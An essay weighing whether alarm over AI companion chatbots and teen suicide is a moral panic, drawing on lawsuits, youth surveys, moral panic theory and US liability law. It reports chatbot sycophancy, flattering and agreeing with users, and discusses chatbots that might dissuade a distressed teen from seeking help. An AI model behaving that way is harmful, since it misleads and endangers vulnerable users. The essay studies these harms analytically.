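# AI chatbot harm and moral panic: how to tell them apart

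## The dispute and the terms it turns on

AI chatbots are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. Since 2024, families in the United States have sued the companies that make them, alleging that long conversations with a chatbot drew a relative, often a teenager, into suicide, self-harm or delusion. Some states have also sued. Two of the best-known cases concern Sewell Setzer III, who died at 14 after months of using Character.AI, and Adam Raine, who died at 16 after months of using ChatGPT.

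Parents have made claims like these before. In the 1980s and 1990s, American families sued musicians and record companies over songs their children had listened to, and sued the publisher of a role-playing game their children had played. Suits over violent video games followed. In almost every case, a grieving family claimed that something young people loved, and most of their elders did not, had killed someone. Nearly all of these suits failed.

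The failure of earlier lawsuits may mean that chatbots are the latest in a long line of scapegoats and that the present alarm is a moral panic, meaning a surge of public alarm about a supposed threat to society's values that is out of proportion to the harm the threat does. Or those defeats may have little bearing on chatbots, because a chatbot answers its user and a recorded song does not. The defeats are in any case weaker evidence than they look, because a judge can dismiss a suit on the grounds that the law protects song lyrics as speech, without deciding whether the lyrics did any harm.

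### AI companions and how they produce a reply

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone builds or uses for an ongoing personal relationship. Companies such as Character.AI and Replika sell products for this purpose. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these products with older chatbots, going back to ELIZA, which an MIT professor created in 1966. The older programs followed scripts, whereas a companion plays a character the user can become attached to. Character.AI users can also design and share their own characters.

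A general assistant can also become a companion, as ChatGPT did for some users even though OpenAI had marketed it as a general-purpose tool. *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which considers companion chatbots unsafe for children, describes how users reacted when OpenAI replaced the ChatGPT model GPT-4o with a newer one in August 2025. Those who had grown attached to GPT-4o objected so strongly that the company restored access for paying customers.

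Nearly all of these products use a large language model, a program that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. When a user sends a message, the software combines it with the company's own instructions (which may describe a character to play), any notes saved from earlier chats and the conversation so far. The model then calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that might follow, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the reply is complete. Nobody writes the reply beforehand, and the same question can get different answers at different times. Each reply also depends partly on what the user has already typed, whether cheerful or despairing.

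Developers also adjust the model after this first training. In one common method, people rate sample answers and the developer tunes the model towards the kind they rate highly. According to Public Citizen, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trace sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, to this step, because raters, like other people, enjoy agreement. That explanation is incomplete, because other researchers have observed sycophancy in models that had not yet been tuned this way.

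### How many people use them

*Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology, found that 72% of American 13- to 17-year-olds had tried an AI companion by spring 2025. This figure is the usual starting point for discussing teenagers' use. It is high partly because the definition was broad. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), it covered all "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", which included ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them that way.

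A few months later, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, asked 1,458 teenagers narrower questions for the Pew Research Center. They found that 64% used chatbots, but only 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The two surveys do not really conflict, because having once tried something that counts as a digital friend is a much lower bar than having gone to a chatbot for comfort. But the rate of harm among teenage users depends on the denominator, and counting 12% of American teenagers as users instead of 72% makes the rate six times as high.

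The newest American figures date from October 2026 and appear in Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which reports another Common Sense Media survey. In that survey, 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time, and 47% did so at least weekly. Nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 had also used AI in their free time, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be 13. These figures cover every kind of use. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, covers something closer to companionship. Among those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or a little under a third of all children of that age. Only 5% of all the children would take such problems to a chatbot before a person.

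Some published figures are higher but need careful reading. In a survey of about 5,500 students by the Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, 90% had used a chatbot and nearly two-thirds used one both for schoolwork and for company or relief from stress, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). The students came from 21 schools and districts that had enrolled with the charity, so they are not a sample of the whole country (The Jed Foundation, *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The best recent figure outside the United States is from Gallup, which surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026).

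Chatbots fit the old pattern badly in one respect, since young people do not seem to love them. Only 11% of the teenage users in the October survey enjoyed AI "a lot". The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that just 4% of young people chose ChatGPT as the platform they could not live without, while 32% of teenagers chose YouTube.

Estimates of chatbot use among adults also depend on what the survey asks. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 Americans for Pew in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots and roughly a quarter used them daily. Far fewer used them for personal reasons, with 10% seeking emotional support and 4% companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five got emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under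 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a much larger group, 27% of adult internet users, because it counts anyone who had used AI for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. About a fifth of that group had turned to AI when lonely, which is about 5% of adult internet users and close to Pew's 4%. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) is the outlier. In its poll of 1,000 adults, 35% had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users, though some respondents may have counted ordinary assistants as companion apps.

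### Three separate questions

Arguments about chatbots and suicide often conflate three questions: whether the public reaction is out of proportion, whether chatbots can cause serious harm, and whether a chatbot caused a particular death. Each question needs different evidence. The first requires comparing the level of alarm with the amount of harm. The second mostly requires studies that compare groups of people, and the third requires records of the life of the person who died.

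An invented case shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a million teenagers use a companion app called Lantern. In one year, 2,020 of them go to hospital after harming themselves, compared with 2,000 among a million similar teenagers who do not use the app. Careful research establishes that Lantern caused the extra 20. Newspapers announce that Lantern has put 2,020 children in hospital, and legislators propose to ban every program that can hold a conversation. One of the 2,020 is a boy who had been ill for a year. He installed Lantern two days before he went to hospital and opened it once, for help with homework.

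The newspapers have exaggerated the harm about a hundredfold, so the reaction is out of proportion. Lantern does cause serious harm, but it did not cause this boy's injury. If he had been one of the 20, only the last conclusion would change. If the press had never noticed Lantern, the same number of children would have been injured, without any panic.

A panic can surround a real harm, so a chatbot may be harmful even if the coverage of it is hysterical. But proof that a chatbot caused one death would not show that the wider alarm is proportionate.

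### The vocabulary of cause

General causation means that something can cause a given kind of harm, as smoking can cause lung cancer. Specific causation means that it did cause that harm in a particular person. For example, smoking may or may not have caused the lung cancer of a smoker who also worked with asbestos for years. A family suing over a suicide needs to show both. A chatbot cannot have contributed to the death if chatbots can never contribute to suicide, but showing that they can does not show that one did in this case.

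A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. If a postman slips on an icy step and breaks his wrist, the ice is a but-for cause, and so is his decision to go to work that day. Because a harm usually has many such causes, courts use further tests to decide which ones a defendant is legally responsible for. A company can't show that its chatbot made no difference just by pointing to a teenager's earlier depression, because the illness and the chatbot may both have been necessary for the harm.

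Relative risk is the rate of an outcome among people exposed to something divided by the rate among comparable people who were not exposed. If 30 in 1,000 smokers and 10 in 1,000 similar non-smokers develop a disease, the relative risk is 3. For Lantern, it is 2,020 divided by 2,000, or 1.01. This is close to 1 because the base rate is already about 2 in 1,000. The base rate is how often the outcome occurs in the population, whether or not people use the product.

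Relative risk also gives a first estimate for an individual. Of the 2,020 Lantern users in hospital, 20 would not be there without the app, so if nothing more is known about a patient, the chance that they are one of the 20 is about 1%. In general, this chance is (RR − 1) / RR, where RR is the relative risk, provided that the app never prevents cases. Evidence about the person can then raise or lower the estimate considerably. The boy's two days of use lower it towards zero, while a year of nightly conversations about self-harm would raise it.

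That proviso matters for chatbots because a relative risk measures only the net effect. If Lantern put 50 teenagers in hospital and kept 50 others out, the relative risk would be 1, and a study of the totals would find no effect even though the app had injured 50 people. One study gives a reason to expect effects in both directions. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) showed real chatbot replies to 19 social workers, therapists and others who work with vulnerable young people. The replies responded to invented messages, each describing a young person in trouble. The practitioners judged some replies likely to help and others likely to do harm, including some that looked appropriate. These are expert judgements about text, and the study did not follow any young people to see what happened next.

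The word "comparable" in the definition also matters a good deal. In the March 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. That ratio of about 1.6 does not measure AI's effect on children, because lonely children may seek out AI, or trouble at home or school may lead to both loneliness and AI use. Common Sense Media points this out itself, and Gault reports that Gallup's researchers attach the same warning to their finding that young people who use AI as a friend are lonelier. Kayla Anderson, who led the Jed Foundation's research, gave NPR a similar caution about the finding that students who turned to AI in distress were also more likely to report a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts.

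### What would make a chatbot's role distinctive

A chatbot plays a distinctive causal role in an injury or death when it contributes something that a song, a game, a search engine or a diary in its place would not have. The but-for test is different because it involves imagining the chatbot removed, not replaced. The long record of failed claims about earlier media is a reasonable guide to the new claims if chatbots contribute only what songs and games could have, but a poor one if they contribute more.

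A 15-year-old might write, late at night, that she can see no way forward. A diary would only record her words, a song would have the same lines for every listener, a game would pass an hour, and a search engine would return a page of links, perhaps with a helpline at the top. A chatbot would write a reply to her. If the reply were bland and left her feeling no different, the chatbot's role would not be distinctive, since a diary would have done as well. But if she had been about to wake her mother and the reply persuaded her to keep it to herself, the chatbot would have done something distinctive, because neither a diary nor a song could respond to her plan and talk her out of it.

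A chatbot can have a distinctive effect without doing harm. It might persuade a hesitant girl to wake her mother, for example, which a diary could not do. A chatbot can also cause harm that is not distinctive. If it gave a teenager dangerous information that a search engine would have supplied just as readily, it might still be at fault, but an older technology could have played the same part in the harm.

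## What moral panic theory can and cannot show

Moral panic theory is about how alarm spreads, and most of it goes back to *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* by the sociologist Stanley Cohen (1972). Cohen studied how Britain reacted to the Mods and Rockers, two groups of young people who chased each other along the beaches of English seaside resorts between 1964 and 1966. One newspaper editor called the trouble "without parallel in English history", and there were rumours that the army had sent reinforcements. Within about five years most people had stopped thinking about either group.

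In Cohen's account, a moral panic usually begins when a condition, event or group of people comes to look like a threat to society's values. Newspapers and broadcasters portray the threat in a simplified, stereotyped way. Cohen calls the people who come to represent it "folk devils". Editors, bishops and politicians denounce the threat, experts offer diagnoses and remedies, and the authorities find new ways of coping or return to old ones. The threat then disappears, sinks from view or gets worse. Some panics survive only in folklore, while others lead to changes in the law.

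Cohen took a more detailed timetable from research on floods and hurricanes. It begins with a warning and the impact, followed by an "inventory", in which people form a first picture of what has happened, and a reaction that runs from rescue to recovery. Cohen acknowledged that the comparison has limits, because people's responses don't change a hurricane, whereas harsh treatment can push a group of young people closer together and into more of the behaviour that others condemned. In a later introduction, Cohen called this link between panics and folk devils the weakest in the book. Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, rejects the comparison with disasters altogether because a flood has no villain.

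### How to tell a panic from a justified alarm

Cohen's sequence would fit a justified alarm nearly as well, since editors and politicians also denounce real dangers. Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), in *Moral Panics*, a book first published in 1994, narrow the idea to five criteria:

- concern, meaning that people worry more than before about what some group is doing;
- hostility towards that group;
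- consensus, which is wide but not necessarily total agreement that the threat is real and serious;
- disproportionality, meaning that the concern goes beyond what a realistic appraisal of the threat would support;
- volatility, meaning that the panic erupts suddenly and may subside just as fast.

Researchers can check four of these criteria using only newspapers, opinion polls and parliamentary records. Disproportionality also requires a measure of the harm, and critics have attacked the theory on this point for decades. Goode reports that the sociologists Waddington (1986) and Cornwell and Linders (2002) argued that nobody can measure concern and danger on a common scale, so nobody can say that one exceeds the other. Cornwell and Linders also held that the fear of LSD in the 1960s was in proportion to the threat. Goode replies that critics cannot hold both positions, because calling a fear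 proportionate already means comparing it with the danger. This reply is fair, but it does not answer a critic who makes only the objection about measurement.

Goode's argument is stronger when it relies on facts about LSD that anyone can check. The press falsely reported that six young men on the drug had gone blind from staring at the sun. In 1967 the journal *Science* published research suggesting that LSD damaged chromosomes. Other scientists refuted it in 1971 but got far less attention. Alcohol, which can cause lasting damage to an unborn child, provoked no comparable outrage in the same years. Goode's other clues to a panic are weaker because a real epidemic would also produce them. They include words such as "epidemic" and "plague", and a rush of activists to attach their own causes to the issue.

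Cohen defends the criterion with an invented example. If about 200 people a year make false claims for asylum, anyone who says that bogus asylum seekers are flooding the country is exaggerating. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on a count, as did the charge of exaggeration in the invented Lantern case. Cohen also allows a problem to be compared with more serious ones, which requires measuring them all. He concedes that the symbolic and emotional side of a public reaction cannot be expressed in numbers.

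Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton raised a different objection in the 1990s. Cohen's panics depended on fairly few newspapers and broadcasters, and on targets who had little chance to reply. McRobbie and Thornton argued that the media had since fragmented, that folk devils could now answer back, and that panic had become a routine device that politicians and advertisers used every day. Cohen accepts that the theory needs updating but doubts that panic is so routine, since some events that set one off, such as the murder of two-year-old James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys in 1993, are neither routine nor familiar. *Social media and moral panics* disputes the hopeful part of the argument, that more voices calm things down, and holds that social media on balance make panic more likely. Chatbot users have answered back, for example when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

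### Why alarms about new media repeat themselves

Kirsten Drotner's 1999 essay *Dangerous Media?* is the usual source for the idea of a media panic. As The Philosophical Salon summarises it, people see a new medium as a threat to traditional values, social ties or mental health, and blame it for troubles that have deeper social causes. The Philosophical Salon applies this to chatbots and concludes that Sewell Setzer's attachment to one reflected his distress rather than caused it. But it also accepts that such technology often amplifies existing problems. If a chatbot amplifies someone's distress, it is one cause of how severe that distress becomes, even if it did not start it.

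In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) asks why alarm about new technology keeps recurring. One of her examples is Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who in 1941 reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. Preston concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema, and likened many of them to alcoholics. Orben remarks that many parents today would be delighted to find their children listening to a radio play instead of looking at their phones.

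Orben divides the cycle into four stages:

1. A new technology takes up more of children's time. People tend to see technology as a force that changes society by itself, so they connect it with whatever else worries them about the young.
2. Politicians take up the cause, because standing up to a technology company is popular and easier than dealing with inequality or cuts to health care. They leave it to scientists to find a solution.
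3. Scientists start work on the new technology almost from nothing.
4. Their results come too late to guide policy. Another technology appears, and the worry moves on to that.

Orben's explanation centers on the third stage. Researchers begin with a practical problem and have no agreed theory of how media affect people, so they can't apply what they learned about radio to television, or what they learned about television to phones. At first they treat the technology as one thing and children as one group, and ask whether the first harms the second. Later they ask which children are harmed and by which content, and whether unhappy children seek the technology out. In 1933, researchers were already asking how the effects of films varied with a child's age, sex and experience, and a 1941 report considered age in the case of radio. But with each new medium, researchers go back to the crude question,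 encouraged by the grants and press coverage that work on the latest worry brings. One of Orben's remedies is to study the uses that set a new technology apart, rather than the technology as a whole. For AI companions, that would include the way they reply.

In Orben's account, worries about radio, comic books and television faded because people turned to something newer, without evidence having settled them. We can therefore infer little from their fading about whether they were justified. Orben also writes that even if no seriously harmful new technology exists yet, it is only a matter of time before one does. More recently, according to the University of Cambridge, she warned that current science "simply cannot deal with the pace of digital technology development", including AI.

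Familiarity is an equally poor test of harm. According to *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, people with personal experience of a new technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts young people. This may explain why each generation fears different things, but people also get used to things that hurt them, such as cigarettes, which were among the most familiar products of the 1950s.

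### Real harms and false alarms

Cohen writes that calling something a moral panic does not imply that it never happened or does not exist. AIDS is a hard test of this claim. Cohen notes that, from the beginning, people explained who was at risk by pointing to the supposed moral failings of gay men and other groups. Concern, hostility and sudden, lurid coverage were easy to find in the 1980s. The hostility was unjust, but the virus was a real danger and has since killed tens of millions of people. It took doctors and epidemiologists to establish how large that danger was.

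The opposite mistake is to take calm as a sign of safety. Over some twenty years, stories came out about serious abuse in British children's homes. Cohen found that officials responded with denial rather than panic, disbelieving the children and covering up for the staff. In the same period, from about 1983, reports spread of secret Satanic cults that abused and sacrificed children. Cohen treats that episode as one of the purest moral panics, although it grew up around child sexual abuse, which was real and fairly common. The size of the public reaction therefore did not show the size of the harm. Cohen even says he would like to encourage something like a moral panic about massacres and torture, because people give them too little attention.

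After the Bulger murder, the trial judge said he suspected that violent videos might be part of the explanation. Newspapers soon suggested that the two boys might have watched the horror film *Child's Play 3*, and *The Sun* staged a public burning of videos. Four months later, a senior police officer said that checks on the families' homes and rental records had found neither that film nor anything like it. Moral panic theory helps explain why so many people believed the story, but showing that the story was wrong required the police checks. With chatbots, saved conversations often show whether the person used the product and what it wrote, but they cannot by themselves establish what difference it made.

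### Who calls the alarm about chatbots a panic

The online magazine Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* (2025) makes the fullest case for calling the alarm a moral panic. It argues that the public believes more about Setzer's death than the evidence supports. Many reports quoted one line from the chatbot as encouragement, although the same message went on to plead with him not to consider suicide. The article likens the case to earlier lawsuits and to alarms about video games and social media. But it accepts that chatbots may cause real problems for some young people, and says that researchers have not had time to reach firm conclusions. If so, nobody can yet say that the alarm is larger than the harm. The article's evidence better supports a smaller claim, that some reporters quoted selectively.

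In Techdirt's *Human Problems*, four American law academics call AI "just the latest technological scapegoat". They argue that suicide has no single cause, and that blaming chatbots draws attention away from underfunded school counselling, unaffordable care and guns in the home. These are good reasons to fund counselling, but they do not rule out a chatbot as one cause among several. The academics accept that in some cases the harm might not have happened without the service, which is the but-for test of causation. Their claim that technology does not cause suicide therefore goes further than their argument supports.

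*The case for treating adults as adults*, by the free-speech group FIRE (the Foundation for Individual Rights in Expression), is mainly about liability. It argues that if companies had to pay for the distress of adult users, they would have to treat everyone as if they were on suicide watch. One can accept this argument and still believe that chatbots hurt some people, and FIRE grants that words can do harm. Its historical claim, that "early panic rarely aligns with long-term reality", is less well supported. FIRE's examples are radio drama, comic books, television and the early web, all of which people now regard as harmless or at least normal. Nobody lists the early warnings about cigarettes or leaded petrol as panics, because they proved right. A list of past panics includes only alarms that people have already dismissed, so it cannot show how often new alarms are mistaken.

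*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, November 2026) accepts the moral panic label for AI in general but finds that it fits badly, because this panic departs from Cohen's model in two ways. The paper says that the people spreading the alarm are largely the heads, chief scientists and investors of the AI companies rather than outside moralists, and that the target is an imaginary superhuman machine rather than a marginal group of people. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that warnings of catastrophe work as advertising, since a product that could destroy civilisation must be powerful, and that they distract the public from present harms such as pollution and surveillance.

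A company can profit from a true warning, so the argument that AI companies profit from warnings about AI does not show that the warnings are false. The argument also applies poorly to AI companions. A company may gain if people think its next model could be dangerously clever, but it is unlikely to gain if they think its current one contributed to a child's death. The alarm over companions comes mostly from parents, clinicians and officials, much as alarm over earlier media did.

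### The five criteria applied to chatbots

People with influence are clearly concerned about chatbots. Families have sued, and California passed a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which Freethink says was inspired by the Setzer case. There is less sign of alarm among ordinary parents. In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) searched eight Reddit forums for posts about young people's use of AI companions from January 2023 to mid-July 2026. They found 1,489 posts in two forums for teenagers but only 139 in six forums for parents, or about three a month. They also cite research in which only about a fifth of parents had talked to their child about appropriate AI use in the previous six months. Parents may worry without posting or talking about it, but one would expect higher numbers if they were panicking.

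Hostility is easy to find in the lawsuits. The complaint by Setzer's mother alleges conduct "so outrageous in character, and so extreme in degree" as to pass all bounds of decency. But the usual kind of folk devil is missing. Cohen says a successful panic needs a suitable enemy, a soft target with little power. He gives this as one reason the British police escaped a panic over their failures after the racist murder of Stephen Lawrence in 1993. AI companies are among the richest and best-connected businesses in the world. The teenagers who use chatbots would make softer targets, but the public mostly treats them as victims. Anger at a company can still be out of proportion, and Freethink suspects that the romantic and sexual content of the conversations adds disgust that has little to do with what caused the death.

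Consensus is partial. Clinicians, regulators and researchers have all voiced concern, while FIRE and Techdirt's contributors oppose much of what they propose. In the Reddit study, parents mentioned risks in 69% of their posts and teenagers in 31%, while teenagers mentioned benefits in 40% and parents in 30%. Those overall figures fit the usual gap between generations, but attachment and dependence came up in 19% of the teenagers' posts and 16% of the parents'. In the classic media panic, adults fear for young people who see nothing wrong, whereas here some young people describe the problem themselves, including one who reported a session of roughly forty hours without food or sleep.

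The two groups differed largely in what they noticed. Parents raised sexual or otherwise age-inappropriate content in 47% of posts, compared with 6% for teenagers. Teenagers described emotional support as a benefit in 27% of posts, compared with 5% for parents. Berkane and colleagues suggest that parents react to what they can see. A sexual message stands out when a parent reads the log, and hours of use at night can be noticed without reading the chat, but a conversation about a quarrel with a friend does not stand out. Parents mainly responded by restricting access and monitoring, which depend on the same visible signs. Only 3% of their posts described using a companion together with the child.

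This makes disproportionality harder to judge, because the same parent could worry too much about sexual role-play and too little about a child who confides in nobody else. But the study cannot be used to determine how much worry would be right. People who post on Reddit are not a representative sample of families, and a parent may be more likely to post after finding something alarming. An AI model also sorted the posts into categories, and people checked a sample. Only 22 posts mentioned a companion encouraging someone to harm themselves or others, and the human coders agreed only moderately about which posts belonged in that group, so the posts cannot be used to calculate a rate of injury.

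The other evidence on disproportionality is also inconclusive. Selective quotation in the Setzer coverage suggests exaggeration, as would any headline that presented one death as typical of millions of users. But Freethink, Techdirt and FIRE do not point to any invented story about chatbots comparable to the one that LSD had blinded six men. Much of the present language will prove excessive if chatbots contribute to very few deaths, but it may prove too mild if they contribute to many.

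Volatility is the hardest of the five to judge while events are still unfolding. The alarm rose quickly after Setzer's mother sued in 2024, but it had not subsided two years later. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) compares some current worries about AI with earlier alarms over portable cameras and drones, which subsided as people grew used to the devices. But people can grow used to a real loss of privacy, and concern about chatbots might also subside because the products improve. In 2025 Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide and self-harm with teenagers, and OpenAI announced alerts for parents whose child seemed to be in acute distress. If measures like these prevented deaths and the public then lost interest, the alarm would have risen and fallen as a panic does, even though the danger had been real.

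## How courts decide whether words caused an injury

In the United States, a family that sues over a death has to pass several legal tests, only some of which are about what caused the death. The court asks whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, whether a product or an idea did the damage, and whether the First Amendment protects it. It also asks whether the defendant's conduct made a difference, and whether the result was too remote for the law to hold the defendant responsible. Judges sometimes vary the order, and a family can lose by failing a single test.

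Some of these are questions of fact, about what happened and what would otherwise have happened. Others are questions of policy, about which rule would be best for society. Juries usually settle disputed facts, while judges decide the policy questions.

### Duty and foreseeability

Many of these suits allege negligence, which means carelessness that injures someone. The defendant must also have had a legal duty to take care. In *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975), the Supreme Court of California held that a Los Angeles radio station had such a duty. In July 1970 the station, KHJ, sent a disc jockey around the city in a red car and announced on air where he was heading. The first listener to find him and meet a condition, such as answering a question, won cash. Two teenagers who had missed one prize followed his car towards the next stop at up to 80 miles an hour, and one of them forced another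 driver off the road, killing him. A jury awarded the dead man's family $300,000 against the station and one of the teenagers.

KHJ argued that it could not have foreseen the accident because the contest had never injured anyone before. The court replied that this confused foreseeability with hindsight and would leave the first victim of any danger without a remedy. The disc jockey had already noticed cars following him from stop to stop. The jury had decided foreseeability, which was a question of fact. Whether KHJ owed a duty was a question of law, and the court said it depended on policy considerations, including morals, convenience and who should bear the loss.

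The court also distinguished between making someone's position worse and failing to help them. People generally have no duty to rescue someone unless the two have a special relationship, but KHJ had created the danger. A chatbot that talks a user out of seeking help makes the user's position worse, whereas one that overlooks a sign of distress may only have failed to help.

### Products and ideas

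If a new toaster catches fire because of a defect, the manufacturer may have to pay even if it took every possible care. This rule, called strict liability, applies to products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit refused to extend it to the contents of a book. The plaintiffs had eaten wild mushrooms after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. The court held that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas are not. It feared that people would stop sharing ideas if they had to pay for injuries that were not their fault. It also rejected the negligence claim because a publisher has no duty to check its authors' facts.

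The plaintiffs' best argument was that other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. The judges answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the mushroom guide was more like a book on how to use one. They added that software may also count as a product when it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

The distinction is one of policy, and it is hard to apply to chatbots because they are software whose output is words. Ayanian notes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically viewed software as a service, which would also put it outside strict liability. Families therefore have good reason to allege a design defect (a fault in how the chatbot is built) and to say as little as possible about the ideas it conveys. The judge in *Garcia*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death, has already had to consider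 how to apply the distinction.

### The First Amendment and incitement

The First Amendment stops the government from punishing most speech because of its content. It also limits private lawsuits, because a court that orders people to pay damages for their words is using the government's power. One exception is incitement. Under the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, speech loses its protection if the speaker intends it to produce imminent lawless action and it is likely to do so. The rule reflects a policy choice in favour of free speech, but applying it involves facts about what the speaker meant and how listeners were likely to react.

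Few speakers fail this test. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Criminal* (2026) reports that an appeals court threw out Ali Al-Timimi's convictions for supporting terrorism because the crimes he urged were neither imminent nor definite enough, and he had not helped anyone commit them. Songs and games are even less likely to count as incitement, since their makers cannot know when anyone will hear or play them.

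The Supreme Court of Minnesota considered speech that encourages suicide in *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert–Dinkel* (2014). Melchert-Dinkel had posed on suicide websites as a suicidal young nurse and befriended Mark Drybrough, a 32-year-old in England, and Nadia Kajouji, a 19-year-old in Canada. Both later died by suicide. Minnesota law made it a crime to advise, encourage or assist a suicide. The court held that the exception for incitement did not apply, because suicide is not a crime and so is not "lawless action".

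A state can still restrict protected speech if the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest, and the judges agreed that preserving life is such an interest. They upheld the ban on assisting suicide but struck down the bans on advising and encouraging it. They read "assisting" as giving a particular person what they need to carry out the act, which can include instructions alone. They read "encouraging" as anything that gives support or courage, including general discussion, so its connection to a death is less direct. Although the court was applying a constitutional test, it drew the line partly by how directly the words were likely to cause harm.

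One justice objected that speech alone is not assistance and warned that the majority's reading could criminalize some books. The majority replied that the law covers only speech aimed at an individual. Dorf on Law's *Suicide, Speech, and the Constitution* (2014) also concluded that the majority was wrong, and suggested that it might have been wrong to strike down part of the law.

In *State of Minnesota vs. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel* (2015), after the case had returned to the lower courts, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld Melchert-Dinkel's conviction for assisting Drybrough's suicide because he had sent detailed instructions. It reversed his conviction for attempting to assist Kajouji's because he had given her encouragement, advice and comfort but no comparable instructions. Under this rule, a person who urges a stranger to die but gives no practical help does not commit the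 crime. Minnesota's courts have also applied the ban to an organisation, upholding a right-to-die group's conviction over the death of a woman who had suffered from chronic pain for a decade, according to MPR News' *Minnesota assisted-suicide conviction upheld for Final Exit* (2016).

Practical help also mattered in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit. A hired killer had relied on *Hit Man*, a manual for contract murder, and the victims' relatives sued its publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting the crime. Middle Tennessee State University's *Hit Man Manual* explains that the court read *Brandenburg* as protecting the abstract teaching that violence is justified, but not preparing people to commit it.

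The decision revived the lawsuit without finding Paladin liable, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. According to Oxford University Press' *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, Paladin conceded that the book was meant to train professional murderers and based its defense entirely on the First Amendment. That concession was unusual, and it would make *Rice* much less useful against a company that had never wanted anyone to get hurt.

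The California court in *Weirum* did not apply *Brandenburg* and held that the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act". Plaintiffs' lawyers have quoted that principle since, but other courts have applied it narrowly. In *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit said that a publisher's work bore no resemblance to the contest in *Weirum*, a race on public roads for a prize.

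### What a dismissal shows about harm

A judge can end a case on grounds other than free speech without deciding what caused the injury. When a defendant asks for a dismissal at the outset, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether the law would provide a remedy if they were. *Winter* ended at a later stage, but also without a decision on causation. The plaintiffs lost even though the court described how they had relied on the book and become critically ill, so their loss doesn't show that bad mushroom guides are harmless.

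A court's decision is evidence about harm only if the court would probably have decided differently had the facts about harm been different. Dismissals on free speech grounds do not meet this condition, so even a hundred of them would provide almost no evidence about whether songs are dangerous. The best-known cases that families lost are *McCollum* (over a rock song), *Watters* (over a role-playing game) and *James* (over violent video games). Their value as evidence depends on which legal tests the families failed and what information the judges had.

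A dismissal for lack of foreseeability can be slightly more informative, because a judge may point out that millions of people heard the song without coming to harm. But that shows only that such injuries are rare. Early victories for families also call for caution, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the chatbot did what the family alleges, which the family must still prove.

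### Cause in fact

Juries usually decide cause in fact with the but-for test. California courts word the test differently and ask whether the conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. Ayanian traces this wording to *Mitchell v. Gonzales*, a 1991 decision of the state's supreme court. He expects the negligence and wrongful death claims against chatbot makers to depend on causation.

The two tests usually give the same answer, but they can differ when more than one cause was enough to produce the injury. Suppose two careless campers start separate fires, which meet and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed. Neither camper is a but-for cause, because the house would have burned anyway. Both are substantial factors, so neither can avoid liability by blaming the other.

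Families often rely on expert witnesses to show general causation. Specific causation can be hard to show even when every message survives. Melchert-Dinkel argued that Drybrough had already made up his mind, had received instructions from someone else, and had died four days after their last contact. The Minnesota Court of Appeals found that Drybrough had still been undecided. It held that the messages needed a direct causal link to the death, but did not have to be the only cause or come immediately before it. This sensibly answers the claim that another person was involved, but it leaves open whether Drybrough would have lived if Melchert-Dinkel had never written to him.

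### Proximate cause and the suicide rule

Proximate cause depends partly on how events unfolded, which is a question of fact, and partly on how far responsibility should extend, which is largely a matter of policy. Without some limit, a person who introduced two future business partners could be liable for everything their company did.

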